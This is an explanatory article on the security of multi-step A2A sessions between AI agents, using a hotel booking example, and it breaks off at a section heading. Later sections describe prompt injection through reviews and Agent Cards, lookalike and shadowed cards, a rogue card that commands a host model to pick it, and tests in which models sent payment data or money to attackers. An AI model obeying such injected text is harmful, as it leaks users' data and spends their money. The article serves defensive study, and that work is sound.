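# Security of Multi-Step Sessions Between AI Agents

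## What is a session between AI agents, and what must be protected in it?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to decide on and carry out steps towards a goal, often with tools and credentials. Some agents work alone, while others hand part of the job to an agent that a different organisation built and runs. For example, a travel assistant might ask a hotel's agent for a room, and the hotel's agent might ask a payment company's agent to collect the money. Such jobs rarely end after one request and one reply. A session is the series of messages that the agents exchange for one task, linked by shared identifiers and a remembered history. Its security depends on who can read or change the messages, join the session undetected, or use it to make an agent act against the person it works for.

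Companies build their agents on different models and platforms, and common protocols save them from building each connection by hand (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). One such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), is an open standard that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks and messages. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. A competing protocol from IBM merged into it in August 2025. According to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's guide for developers (2026), more than 150 organisations support the standard. The text of version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and that August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's arm for agent software. Ghumare warns that almost every guide from 2025, Ghumare's own included, is now wrong about individual fields.

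### Who takes part

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room for under $600. The traveller is the assistant's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The hotel has its own online agent, whose principal is the hotel. When the assistant contacts the hotel's agent, the assistant is the client agent, which asks for work, and the hotel's agent is the remote agent, which is run separately and receives the request. These roles apply only within one exchange. If the hotel's agent then asks a payment agent to charge the traveller, the hotel's agent is the client in that exchange.

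A trust boundary, the line between components run by different administrators, separates the assistant from the hotel's agent. A2A treats everything beyond that line as opaque. As Ghumare describes it, the client agent has a description of the other agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The assistant therefore cannot inspect the hotel's agent to find out whether it is honest or whether somebody has tampered with it, and has to rely on what the agent sends back.

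The hotel's reply enters the assistant's context, which is all the text and data that an agent's model has available when it chooses its next step. The context also holds the traveller's request, the developer's instructions, and perhaps a calendar and some old emails. Much of the trouble peculiar to agents starts with this mixture, because the model may act on any of it. A2A uses the word "context" in another sense. Its "context identifier" is only a label that groups the messages and tasks of one conversation.

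### One booking from start to finish

The session begins when the assistant downloads an Agent Card, a file that an A2A agent publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. No standard registry of agents exists, so the assistant has to learn the domain from a catalogue or its own settings. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference, the card contains the agent's name and description, the addresses at which to reach it and a list of skills with example requests. It can also name the organisation behind the agent and the accepted forms of login, and carry digital signatures. Anyone may fetch the card without logging in, since new clients could not otherwise discover the agent, but an agent can keep a fuller version for clients that have logged in. The protocol gives the skills no fixed meaning. They consist of names, descriptions, tags and examples, so the assistant's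 choice between two hotels can depend on how a model interprets what each hotel wrote about itself.

Next the assistant logs in. The card may require an API key (a long secret string), ordinary web authentication, a login through the OAuth or OpenID Connect standards, or a cryptographic certificate. The assistant gets the credential separately and attaches it to its requests.

Then it sends its first message, asking for a room for these dates under $600. Every message has an identifier that the sender creates, a role, and one or more parts, which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The role can be "user" or "agent", and it marks only direction. Every message from client to server is therefore labeled "user", whether a person typed it or a model composed it after reading a web page.

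The hotel's agent can answer a trivial question with a single message. For a booking, it creates a task, A2A's unit of work, and returns a task identifier for the job and a context identifier for the conversation. According to Microsoft (2026), the remote agent assigns the context identifier at the first interaction, the client sends it back on later turns, and one context identifier can cover many tasks. A client's message may carry both identifiers, one or neither. If it carries both, they must match. If it carries only the task identifier, the server infers the context from it. A2A defines no separate session object. The two identifiers, and whatever records the agents keep under them, link the messages into a session even if the network connection closes and reopens.

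The task now moves through a set of states. While in progress, it is "submitted" or "working". It can pause in two other states, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as a need for additional user input ("input required") and a need for authentication ("authentication required"). It ends as "completed", "failed" or "canceled", or as "rejected" if the remote agent decided not to do the work. By default, the assistant's call waits until the task pauses or ends. For slower jobs, the assistant can ask for the state from time to time, keep a connection open for a stream of updates, or register a web address to which the hotel's agent sends updates. With the third method, the hotel's agent contacts the traveller's side instead of the reverse, and someone could send a forged notice to the same address. A2A therefore requires the hotel's agent to include credentials that the assistant supplied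 for this purpose, and the receiver must check that the notice concerns a task it created.

Say the hotel has a non-refundable room at $540 and one with free cancellation at $590. Its agent sets the task to "input required" and asks which one the traveller wants. The assistant checks with the traveller, or decides alone, and sends a second message with the same task identifier. The hotel's agent might then switch the task to "authentication required", because it cannot charge anyone without approval. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) stresses that this switch does not itself authorize anything. An agent must also not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages in the same task.

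Finally, the hotel's agent delivers an artifact (A2A's term for a task's output), here a confirmation with a booking number, and marks the task "completed". A finished task accepts no more messages, but the conversation can continue. If the traveller wants a late checkout, the assistant opens a new task under the same context identifier.

How much of the conversation the hotel's side then keeps depends on the software. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a broker that loads the earlier conversation into each new task when the caller reuses the context identifier, if the login ties the caller to a stable user identity. In the system that Microsoft describes, the specialised agents keep no state, and the coordinating agents have to share the history with them. With either design, a sentence from Monday's conversation can re-enter a model's context on Thursday,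 after the connection that carried it has closed.

A2A often appears alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and people confuse the two. MCP connects AI applications to tools and data. The hotel's agent might use it to look up free rooms in the reservation database, choosing the operation and getting a result. With A2A, the assistant hands over a piece of work and leaves the method to the other agent. One booking will commonly involve both, since the hotel's agent receives the job over A2A and calls its own tools over MCP, which the assistant can't see. A2A maintains continuity through task and context identifiers, while MCP's maintainers have removed sessions from their protocol.

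### What each agent knows, holds and may do

The payment opens a second session. This time the hotel's agent is the client, so it reads the payment agent's card, logs in and receives a new pair of identifiers. MuleSoft documents this arrangement for its brokers. The broker in the middle matches the identifiers it issued to its own client with those it received from the next broker, and the client never sees the second pair. By default, then, no single identifier links the traveller's request to the charge. Of the three agents, only the hotel's can connect the two sessions. A2A does not cover the movement of money. Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing payment authorisation as a separate layer beside it.

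Suppose further that the traveller's card number sits with the payment company, and that the traveller has allowed the assistant to approve one charge of under $600. The three agents then start from these positions:

| Agent | Knows | Holds | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's assistant | Travel dates, the $600 limit, the traveller's calendar, emails and home address | A login for the hotel's agent; the power to approve one charge | Compare rooms, answer questions about this stay, approve one charge under $600 |
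| Hotel's agent | The guest's name and dates, the $600 limit (the request contained it), prices, other guests' bookings | Access to the reservation system; a login for the payment agent | Offer and reserve rooms, request one charge at the agreed price |
| Payment agent | Card details, the amount, the name of the hotel | Access to the card network | Charge the card once after approval and report the outcome |

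The assistant has access to much more information than a hotel booking requires, and the hotel's agent can access the records of people unconnected to this traveller. An attacker may want this information rather than the room.

### The tools that already exist, and prompt injection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. When the assistant connects, the hotel's server presents a certificate from an authority the assistant's software already trusts, confirming that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the hotel's domain name. The two computers agree on secret keys, encrypt everything that follows and detect any changes made in transit. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate. A2A calls for https addresses in any real deployment, so every deployed session should have at least ordinary TLS. But TLS protects only a single connection,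 so a gateway that accepts the connection on the hotel's behalf can read the plain text.

A digital signature protects a document no matter how many servers it passes through. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value from the document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the value and that the document has not changed since. The check does not show whether the document is true or whether the signer deserves trust.

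An access token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, and OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for issuing one. In a common version, the traveller logs in at an authorisation server and agrees to certain permissions, called scopes. The server then gives the assistant a token for those scopes, and the assistant never sees the traveller's password. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Scopes also tend to be coarse. Google Cloud lists eleven operations in its A2A service, from reading a task to cancelling one, and accepts either of the same two scopes for all of them, though sending an ordinary message also requires a further permission. Such a scope gives access to the service but does not set a limit such as "one room, under $600".

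All three tools deal with who sent something, who can read it and whether it changed, but not with what the text does to a model that reads it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's context that makes the model follow instructions its principal did not give. The text can sit in a web page, an email or another agent's reply. If the hotel's agent reads guest reviews before it recommends a room, and one review contains a command addressed to AI systems, TLS will deliver that command intact. The model may then carry out the command or ignore it, depending on the model, the wording and the safeguards in place.

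### What counts as a breach

Security engineers usually describe what they protect in terms of a few properties, and each applies to an agent session, sometimes in an unusual way.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. It is breached if a gateway operator reads the traveller's dates without permission. It is also breached if the hotel's agent asks why the traveller needs a quiet room and the assistant mentions a medical appointment from the calendar, even though the connection's encryption is intact.

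Integrity means that nobody alters data without the right to do so. Someone violates it by changing $540 to $640 between the hotel and the assistant, or by adding an agreement that never took place to the stored history. Altering the history is probably worse, because the model uses it again at every later step.

Authentication confirms that a party is who it claims to be. It fails when the assistant sends the booking request to a fake hotel agent, or when the payment agent accepts a charge from a program posing as the hotel agent.

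Authorisation determines whether a party may do what it is trying to do, and it can fail even when authentication succeeds. The payment agent can be certain that a request comes from the real hotel's agent and still wrongly charge $900, or charge $540 twice. Authorisation also covers reading data. If a logged-in customer can open another customer's booking task just by supplying its identifier, the hotel's agent has an authorisation flaw. Ghumare therefore tells developers to limit every task lookup to what the caller has a right to see.

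Availability means that the session works when its parties need it. A flood of junk traffic can take the hotel's server offline, as it could any website. An agent session also allows a slower attack, in which a partner repeatedly returns the task to "input required" by asking another question. The assistant keeps paying for model calls to answer until the room has gone to someone else.

Prompt injection is a method of attack, so it does not need a property of its own. Depending on the command, it can leak a calendar, add a false entry to the history, cause an excessive charge or stall a booking.

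### Five positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do depends first of all on where the attacker stands.

An outsider on the network has no account with either party and no part in the conversation. If TLS is properly configured, the outsider can still see that the assistant contacted the hotel, when, and roughly how much data passed, and may be able to block the connection. The outsider can also download the public Agent Card and try requests with stolen or guessed identifiers. Under A2A's rules, a server should give the same answer for a task that does not exist as for one the caller is not allowed to see, because different answers would let an outsider discover real identifiers by guessing.

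An intermediary is a gateway, broker, host or platform that the messages pass through. Usually one of the parties put it there. If it handles the plain text, it can copy, change, delay or drop messages, and a broker like MuleSoft's has to keep the identifiers for both sides to work. An agent in the middle of a chain has the same power over whatever it forwards. Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read a password or token sent in the messages.

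An impostor pretends to be one of the parties, and forging an Agent Card is an obvious way to do it. In its analysis of A2A, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranked spoofed cards and weak server identity at the top of the threats to agent frameworks. The security company Palo Alto Networks described a variant called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A client that picks up the copy will see the right name and skills, but the address will lead to the attacker's server.

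A dishonest or compromised partner is the hotel's real agent, at its real address and with valid credentials, so it passes every identity check. The hotel may have built it to charge guests as much as they will accept (the traveller's request revealed that $599 would be acceptable), or a criminal may have taken it over. It can lie about prices, ask for data that the booking does not need and slip instructions into its answers. Because A2A hides each agent's inner workings from the other, an honest hotel agent and a hostile one look much the same to the assistant.

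An attacker who writes content that an agent reads may never connect to any of the three agents. The attacker could be a former guest who posts a review, a stranger who emails the traveller, or a company that edits its own web page, and a model eventually reads the text. Cards can carry such text too. Palo Alto Networks calls this context poisoning, where a card's descriptions and example requests bring injected instructions into the client agent's model. This attacker starts with the least access of any considered here and ordinarily sees no replies, unless the injected command makes an agent send them somewhere. But the attacker can gain a stronger position by using a review to take control of the hotel's honest agent, because the assistant is then dealing with a compromised partner that has valid credentials.

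## How does securing an agent session differ from securing ordinary internet nodes?

A node is any computer with an address on a network, such as the hotel's web server or the traveller's phone. Suppose the traveller books without agents, by filling in a form on the hotel's website. TLS identifies the hotel's domain and protects the form in transit. The hotel's server then checks each request against fixed rules. The arrival date has to be a date, the room type has to be on a list, and a guest has to log in to see an existing booking. If a request breaks a rule, the server rejects it every time.

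Engineers get all three of these wrong fairly often, and much ordinary security work consists of fixing them. But they know what a correct system looks like. A tester can write down which requests the server should accept and check that it accepts no others. This is much harder with a language model at each end, because nobody can list in advance everything a model might do with a piece of text. The certificate, the encryption and the login work as well as before, but they cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

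### What changes when a model reads the message

When a guest types a special request into the hotel's web form, the server stores the text and prints it on the front desk's sheet. If the hotel's agent reads the same text, a sentence in it can change what the agent does next. This resembles SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the guest's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. There is no equivalent fix for language models. The hotel can choose a model trained to resist commands in guests' text, filter what the agent reads and restrict its tools, but it cannot prove that no special request will ever steer the agent.

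A valid identity does not show that its holder is competent or honest. The same is true of a website's certificate, but a person booking a room can look at the page, notice that the photographs seem odd and go elsewhere. An assistant booking the room judges the hotel from descriptions the hotel wrote about itself. An agent's competence can also change while its identity stays the same. The hotel might replace its agent's model overnight and keep the same domain, key and Agent Card. If the new model misreads "two nights from Friday" and the old one did not, the agent will still pass every identity check.

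When paying on the website, the traveller sees the amount and approves it. In the agents' version, the approval passes through the assistant and the hotel's agent, and the payment agent may never have exchanged a message with the traveller or the assistant. It can verify the hotel's login, but unless the request includes proof of the approval, it must rely on the hotel's claim that the limit was $600. Delegation chains like this are older than AI agents. Cloud services constantly make requests on behalf of users, but usually inside one company, where one administrator sets the rules for every step.

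The usual rule of giving each party only what it needs still applies to an agent session, but the need becomes clear only as the conversation goes on. The designer of a web form decides once which facts the hotel needs. An assistant that sent only those facts would be safer but less useful. To choose between a non-refundable room at $540 and a flexible one at $590, it has to use the traveller's calendar and email to estimate how likely the trip is to be cancelled. Once it discusses the choice with the hotel's agent, some of that evidence may cross the trust boundary.

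Websites use cookies, small pieces of data that the browser returns with each request, to recognise a visitor after a connection closes. A thief who copies a login cookie can often use the visitor's account. An agent's task identifier works in much the same way, but it can restore a whole conversation for a model to act on, whereas a cookie might restore a shopping basket. The work can also move between devices. *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* (Peet and Lourens, 2026), published on GitHub's engineering blog, presents an open protocol that keeps agent sessions accessible across editors, apps, phones and the cloud. The protocol serves one user's devices rather than two companies' agents, but the security problem is similar. A task may still be running after the user has lost the phone that started it, or after the user's permission to do the work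 has ended.

Finally, a sequence of messages can be unacceptable even when each message is acceptable on its own. Suppose the hotel's agent asks when the guest will arrive, whether the whole family is coming, whether they need a kennel for a pet, and which address should go on the invoice. Each question has an innocent reason, but together the answers reveal that a particular house will be empty for four days. A dishonest partner can also exploit the order of messages by inserting instructions between a request and its answer, an attack known as agent session smuggling. Banks already look for suspicious patterns across many card payments, but payments have a fixed format and banks have years of confirmed fraud to learn from, while a monitor for agents has to judge free conversation about almost anything.

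### Which of these problems are old?

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, compare agent communication with the history of the internet. They take five qualities that the internet's designers had to achieve (scalability, security, real-time response, high performance and manageability) and ask how agents make each one harder to achieve. Their analysis is conceptual, without experiments, so it can identify likely problems but not measure how often they occur. They sort the security problems into three groups.

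One group of problems concerns authentication and authorisation. An impostor may pose as a trusted agent, and permissions may grow as one agent passes them to the next. Both problems are old. Du and colleagues add what they call capability authentication, which means checking that an agent has the skills or permissions it advertises. Ordinary certificates do little of this. Du and colleagues want to write an agent's capabilities into its credentials so that others can verify them. That seems workable for permissions, since a hotel chain could certify that a given agent may sell its rooms. Skills are harder to certify, because somebody would have to test whether the agent handles refunds correctly, for example, and the result might no longer hold after the next model update.

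Another group concerns communication and data transmission. Without strong end-to-end encryption, an attacker between two agents may read, alter or replay their messages. These attacks are decades old, and TLS stops them on any single connection. Du and colleagues put context leakage in the same group, because agents must share background information to cooperate and may disclose personal schedules or a company's private knowledge. They recommend "least context exposure", meaning that agents remove or isolate whatever the other side does not strictly need. This adapts an old principle, but applying it poses a new difficulty because the sender is a model that has to decide, sentence by sentence, what the task requires.

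The last group, governance and accountability, includes spam, misinformation, harmful output, the difficulty of assigning blame after a mistake, and the manipulation of agent discovery. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, returns an address for an exact name. Finding an agent is closer to using a search engine, since the client describes a need and receives ranked options. A hotel's agent could pad its description or invent usage statistics to rise in the ranking, as websites have long done with search engines. Du and colleagues propose reputation scores, signed records and tamper-resistant logs. A signed log would help settle whether the hotel's agent really offered $540, but not why the assistant's model accepted a worse offer. People can also manipulate reputation scores.

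Most of this list consists of known problems in a new setting. Heather Flanagan, a writer on digital identity, reached a similar view after the IETF's November 2026 meeting. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), she argues that standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and that AI brings back the poorly solved parts at greater speed and scale. Scale matters because, as Du and colleagues point out, if every agent talks to every other, the number of links grows with the square of the number of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. Two companies can sign a contract and exchange keys by hand, but doing that for half a million pairs is impractical, so agents have to deal with others they have no prior arrangement with.

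The most important omission in the paper's security analysis is prompt injection. The closest material is a warning, under manageability, that a model may misinterpret an instruction and that two agents may understand the same words differently. The paper's example is "emergency task", which could mean a shutdown to an industrial robot and a faster delivery to a logistics robot. Such confusion can reasonably be treated as an operating fault on the ordinary internet, but with agents an attacker can cause the misreading on purpose and profit from it. The internet's architecture offers the least guidance on this difference because its security protocols were never meant to control how the receiver interprets a message.

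### The dispute over a session layer

Engineers disagree about how many new mechanisms this requires. Much of the debate takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body behind the TLS and OAuth standards. An IETF working group needs a charter defining its scope, and supporters of a new group often present the idea first at a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, an open meeting where others can object.

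At the IETF's March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Jennings (2026), in *AI Protocols*, proposed a session protocol for agents, along with work on calling services, involving humans and limiting access tokens. The minutes of a separate meeting on agent security (*Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*) list several gaps, including overly coarse access control, too little continuous monitoring and the loss of security context. In the hotel example, security context would be lost if the payment agent received a request for $540 without a record of who approved it.

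Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, then requested a session aimed at forming a working group, "agentproto" for short. The request followed a rush of competing and overlapping agent protocols over the past year, according to RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*. Some of the supporters had also written Internet-Drafts, working documents that have no official standing and lapse after six months. In one from July, Sarker (2026) accepts that MCP and A2A complement each other and that developers have adopted both widely, but argues that they still don't define how agents find each other across organisations, prove a chain of delegation, continue a session, or transport mixed media.

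The session took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' records, and the attributions to speakers are provisional. The proponents, from companies including Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, derived their requirements from six patterns of use:

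- a single agent
- an orchestrator that directs other agents
- a long-running task that stops for authorisation
- a chain of peers
- several agents reasoning towards agreement
- an agent that reaches tools and data through an interface

The hotel booking combines at least three of these. It pauses for approval of the charge, runs from the assistant through the hotel to the payment company, and includes a step where the hotel's agent uses a tool to look up rooms.

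The proponents illustrated the shortcomings of existing protocols with a business traveller who asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to overtake any slow file transfer, reach every agent working on the hotel and leave the flight alone. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, treats each request separately. WebSocket keeps a connection open, but it cannot give one message priority over another or close only part of an exchange. The proponents wanted a session layer between application protocols such as A2A and the transport protocols that move data. It would link each sub-task to its parent task, restore context after a failure, let an agent rejoin, detect loops and keep material from one task out of another. Separating tasks in this way clearly helps security, since a traveller's family plans should not turn up in a business booking.

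Mark Nottingham asked why building sessions into the protocol would be better than managing them at the endpoints. The question draws on the old internet design principle of keeping the network simple and leaving complicated functions to the programs at either end. Richard Barnes suggested that this looked like an application problem, and asked for an example of such a session layer in a less changeable setting. Barnes also noted that DNS, HTTP, the email protocol SMTP and other successful protocols have no way to pause and resume. George Fletcher doubted that the proposal was specific to AI. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the A2A and MCP communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild on an IETF protocol. Both sides raised MCP's decision to drop protocol-level sessions. Maxwell Gerber wondered how a session layer would work with a protocol that no longer had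 sessions, while Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties as evidence that a new protocol was needed.

The sceptics have the better case when only one organisation needs the record. The hotel can store its own conversation history, protect it and reload it after a crash without help from the IETF. Several participants pointed out that trust boundaries make this harder. The payment agent needs to know what the traveller approved, but the hotel's agent sits between them and has a motive to change it. Better storage at the hotel does not solve this problem, so the parties need a common format for the approval that lets the payment agent verify it independently. A2A or an OAuth extension could carry such a record, so this need alone does not justify a new layer.

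Some speakers looked for a smaller project. Ted Hardie suggested describing the work as setting up and managing the transfer of context between parties, so that the A2A and MCP communities would not see it as a replacement for their protocols. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has a context identifier, and Brian Trammell replied that the group could define what such an identifier means and let A2A use the definition. Hardie also warned against confusing a token that links a message to a larger goal with a token that authorises an action. If the payment agent accepted the trip's identifier as permission to charge, anyone who copied it from a log could spend the traveller's money.

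Stephen Farrell raised perhaps the most serious security objection, which was that the authorisation information agents would pass around is very complicated and no proof of concept shows that they can handle it safely. He suggested waiting for others to produce one and then deciding which gaps to fill. Cullen Jennings, one of the proponents, agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but saw the IETF's strict standards as a reason to do the work there.

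A session layer would not solve prompt injection. The draft charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", though Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. The exclusion is understandable, because a transport standard cannot determine how a model interprets a sentence, but it limits what the layer could achieve. For example, if a guest review containing malicious instructions had entered the hotel agent's context before a crash, restoring that context would also restore the instructions.

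### The votes, and what followed

The chairs ended with several shows of hands. Participants supported forming a working group with the proposed charter by 154 to 51, with 5 offering no opinion, but rejected the charter's initial scope by 124 to 38, with 40 offering no opinion. Large majorities thought that the need for interoperability was clear (155 to 30) and that the IETF was the right place for the work (158 to 30). A smaller majority (124 to 72) thought the problem was well understood, solvable and useful to solve. One proponent, Laurent Ciavaglia, cautioned against treating a vote on whether the scope was correct as a vote on whether it was complete. Even so, it seems that people wanted a group but had not agreed on what it should do.

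When asked about future work, 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols, 28 said they would not, and 40 had no opinion. Standards can fail because too few people implement them, and Eliot Lear reminded the room of an earlier framework document that arguably nobody had ever deployed.

These votes did not charter the group. According to the IETF minutes, they were non-binding, and the chairs were to confirm consensus on the mailing list. Charles Eckel, the area director overseeing the session, confirmed that the effort would get a new mailing list and encouraged more work on the charter. Someone from the MCP project had already proposed a change to the charter text, which the proponents took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

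When the IETF met again in San Francisco in November, Flanagan found that identifying agents was a recurring theme. It came up in the OAuth group, in a group on the identity of software running across several systems, and in a new BoF session called AUDIT. The proposal for that session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, calls for common audit records and a way to pass audit information from one interaction to the next, so that an auditor could establish which authority an agent had used and how its permissions had changed. It takes up Naveed Ihsanullah's question in Vienna about who remains responsible for an agent's actions after its session has ended and its credentials have expired. The agenda for the AUDIT session lists agentproto as related work but does not give its status, so it is unclear whether the IETF has chartered agentproto since the July vote.

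### Ordinary node security and agent sessions compared

Companies that already run agents have to deal with these gaps while the standards work continues. The table shows what they can reuse from ordinary internet security and what they have to add.

| Property | What ordinary node security supplies | What an agent session still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A certificate that ties a key to a domain; a login for the client | Evidence of whom the agent represents, what it is competent to do and whether it has changed |
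| Protection of messages | Encryption and detection of changes on each connection | Protection that lasts when messages pass through gateways and other agents |
| Handling of input | Fixed formats, with rejection of anything that breaks the rules | Limits on what a model can do after it reads hostile text, since filtering will miss some of it |
| Authorisation | A check that this caller may use this service or record | Proof of what the principal approved, with limits on amount, purpose and further delegation |
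| Confidentiality | Access rules for stored records; encryption in transit | A decision, at each reply, about which parts of the context the partner needs |
| Continuity | Cookies, tokens and expiry times for returning visitors | Protected history, fresh permission checks when work resumes, and a way to withdraw authority from a running task |
| Conduct over time | Rate limits and fraud detection for familiar, structured transactions | Checks on whether the whole conversation still serves the original task |
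| Accountability | Server logs and signed documents | Linked records across organisations that show who authorised each action and who answers for the agent |

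## How can an agent tell who it is talking to?

Suppose the traveller's assistant booked a room through the hotel's agent last month and is now booking another. It connects and receives a valid certificate. Before it sends any dates, it might need to check that the agent is the same one as last month, belongs to the hotel, has the skills its Agent Card lists, and will deal honestly. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people tend to treat them as one and call an agent "verified". Cryptography helps much more with some of them than with others.

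### What cryptography can establish

The easiest claim for an agent to prove is that it is the same agent as before. If the assistant kept the agent's public key from last month, it can send a random number it has never used before and ask the agent to sign it. A valid signature shows that the other party has the matching private key. The check needs no outside authority. However, a thief who has copied the private key would also pass, and the check cannot detect a new model or a new owner using the old key.

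A key alone does not show which organisation it belongs to. Someone the assistant already trusts has to vouch for the link, such as a certificate authority that checked who controls the hotel's domain, or a hotel chain that signs a list of its agents' keys. Cryptography can then prove that the authority or the chain vouched for the link, but not that it checked carefully first.

A signature on a claim about an agent's skills shows only who made the claim. A signed report from an independent tester would be better evidence, but it might no longer be accurate after the hotel next updates its model.

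Cryptography cannot show that a partner is honest. A fraudster can keep the same key for years, register a real company and pass every test, then cheat when a large enough payment arrives. Contracts, reputation and the threat of prosecution give a partner reasons to act honestly, and the agent can limit what it puts at risk.

### Lookalike cards

The simplest way to impersonate an agent is to present a card that closely resembles the real one. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026), a set of security tests for A2A systems, asked agents to pick out one genuine card among ten lookalikes, which a language model had produced by making small changes to genuine cards. The agents failed in 82.0% of trials in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. These are averages over several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, which did best.

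A random guess among eleven cards would be wrong about 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than guessing. A stronger model might notice clumsy fakes, but it would have little evidence for detecting a good copy, because the text of a card contains no proof of where the card came from. The failure rate also depends on the number of fakes, so an attacker who could place only one in a catalogue would presumably succeed less often.

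An altered card can divert a booking to the wrong address. According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, a substituted card can also drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. TLS does not help once the assistant has accepted the wrong address. The attacker's server has a valid certificate for the attacker's own domain, so the assistant makes an encrypted connection to the attacker.

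The risk of impersonation therefore depends on where the assistant gets the card. If the assistant fetches it from the hotel's domain, an impostor has to imitate the domain as well. That is harder than copying a card, but criminals often do it with misspelled names, and a misspelled domain can still get a valid certificate. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery*, clients can also search a curated registry by skill, tag or provider name. The assistant then relies on the registry's operator to have checked who submitted each entry.

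### Winning work through exaggeration

An agent can also attract work under its own name by lying about what it can do. A consultant at SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, demonstrated this in *Agent In the Middle*. The consultant set up four dummy agents on one computer: one that repeated text, one for the weather, one for converting currency, and a rogue. A language model acted as the host agent, with instructions to give each task to the most suitable agent based on the agents' cards. The rogue's description included a claim that it did everything well and an instruction to always choose it.

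The consultant then asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate, but it chose the rogue because the rogue supposedly gave priority to every task and was more versatile. A real attacker in that position would receive the data sent with each task and could return a false exchange rate.

This shows that the attack can work, but not how often. LevelBlue reports a single question, names no model and gives no success rate. The rogue agent's card also combined a boast with a command, so it's unclear whether the boast alone would have worked. This matters because a filter might catch a command to the reader but miss a boast like "the best rates in the city", which is ordinary advertising.

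Better identity checks would not have stopped the rogue agent. In the demonstration, the attacker is assumed to have taken over an agent already on the host's list, so the agent's address, key and card would all have been genuine. The host could have avoided sending it the work by following a fixed rule that sends currency questions only to agents approved for currency. Such a rule reduces the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it also gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong agent.

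Li and colleagues tested the opposite kind of false card, which leaves out some of what the agent can do. They placed one agent with hidden, undeclared functions in an otherwise honest system adapted from the A2A project's sample code. The system did not detect the agent in any trial. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The missed detections probably reflect the sample system more than the skill of the attack, since nothing in the protocol compares an agent's conduct with its card.

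### Instructions hidden in cards

An attacker can use an agent card to control the client agent as well as to get work from it. Keysight, a maker of network-testing equipment, simulated this attack in March 2026 with a hotel booking and described it in *Agent Card Poisoning*. The host agent collected remote agents' cards in advance, and one card's description contained hidden instructions. Later, a user asked for a room and supplied a name, a city, dates and payment card details. The host put this request, all the stored agent cards and a list of its tools into the model's context and asked the model for a plan.

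The first step in the model's plan was to send the whole booking, including the payment card, to an address the attacker controlled. The second was to pass the job to the hotel's agent in the normal way. The host carried out both steps. Because the booking went ahead, the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

Keysight does not name the model or say how often the attack succeeded, and the article introduces a simulation of the attack in the company's own testing product. The host was also unusually easy to exploit because its model could send data to any web address and run Python code. If the host had allowed outgoing requests only to approved addresses, the theft would have failed even though the model obeyed the card.

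In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), Yedidel Louck of Ariel University measured how often a similar attack succeeded. A marketplace entry for a payment agent contained an instruction to send the user's money to the attacker's wallet. Louck presented the instruction in three ways, as a compliance rule, a technical override and a claim of authority, and tested each model 180 times. The attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's wallet, not if it quoted the address while refusing.

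| Model | Trials in which it selected the attacker's wallet |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The three wordings worked about equally well overall. Model size does not explain the differences, since the attack never worked on the small Claude 3 Haiku but usually worked on the larger GPT-4o. Louck attributes the resistance to alignment training, which is plausible, but the experiment compared finished products from five companies and did not vary the training. Zero successes in 180 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%, which would be a lot for a service that handles thousands of payments a day. An agent's owner may well choose a cheap model, and the client usually cannot see which model its partner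 runs, so it cannot assume that the model is a resistant one.

### Mistakes that no model gets a chance to notice

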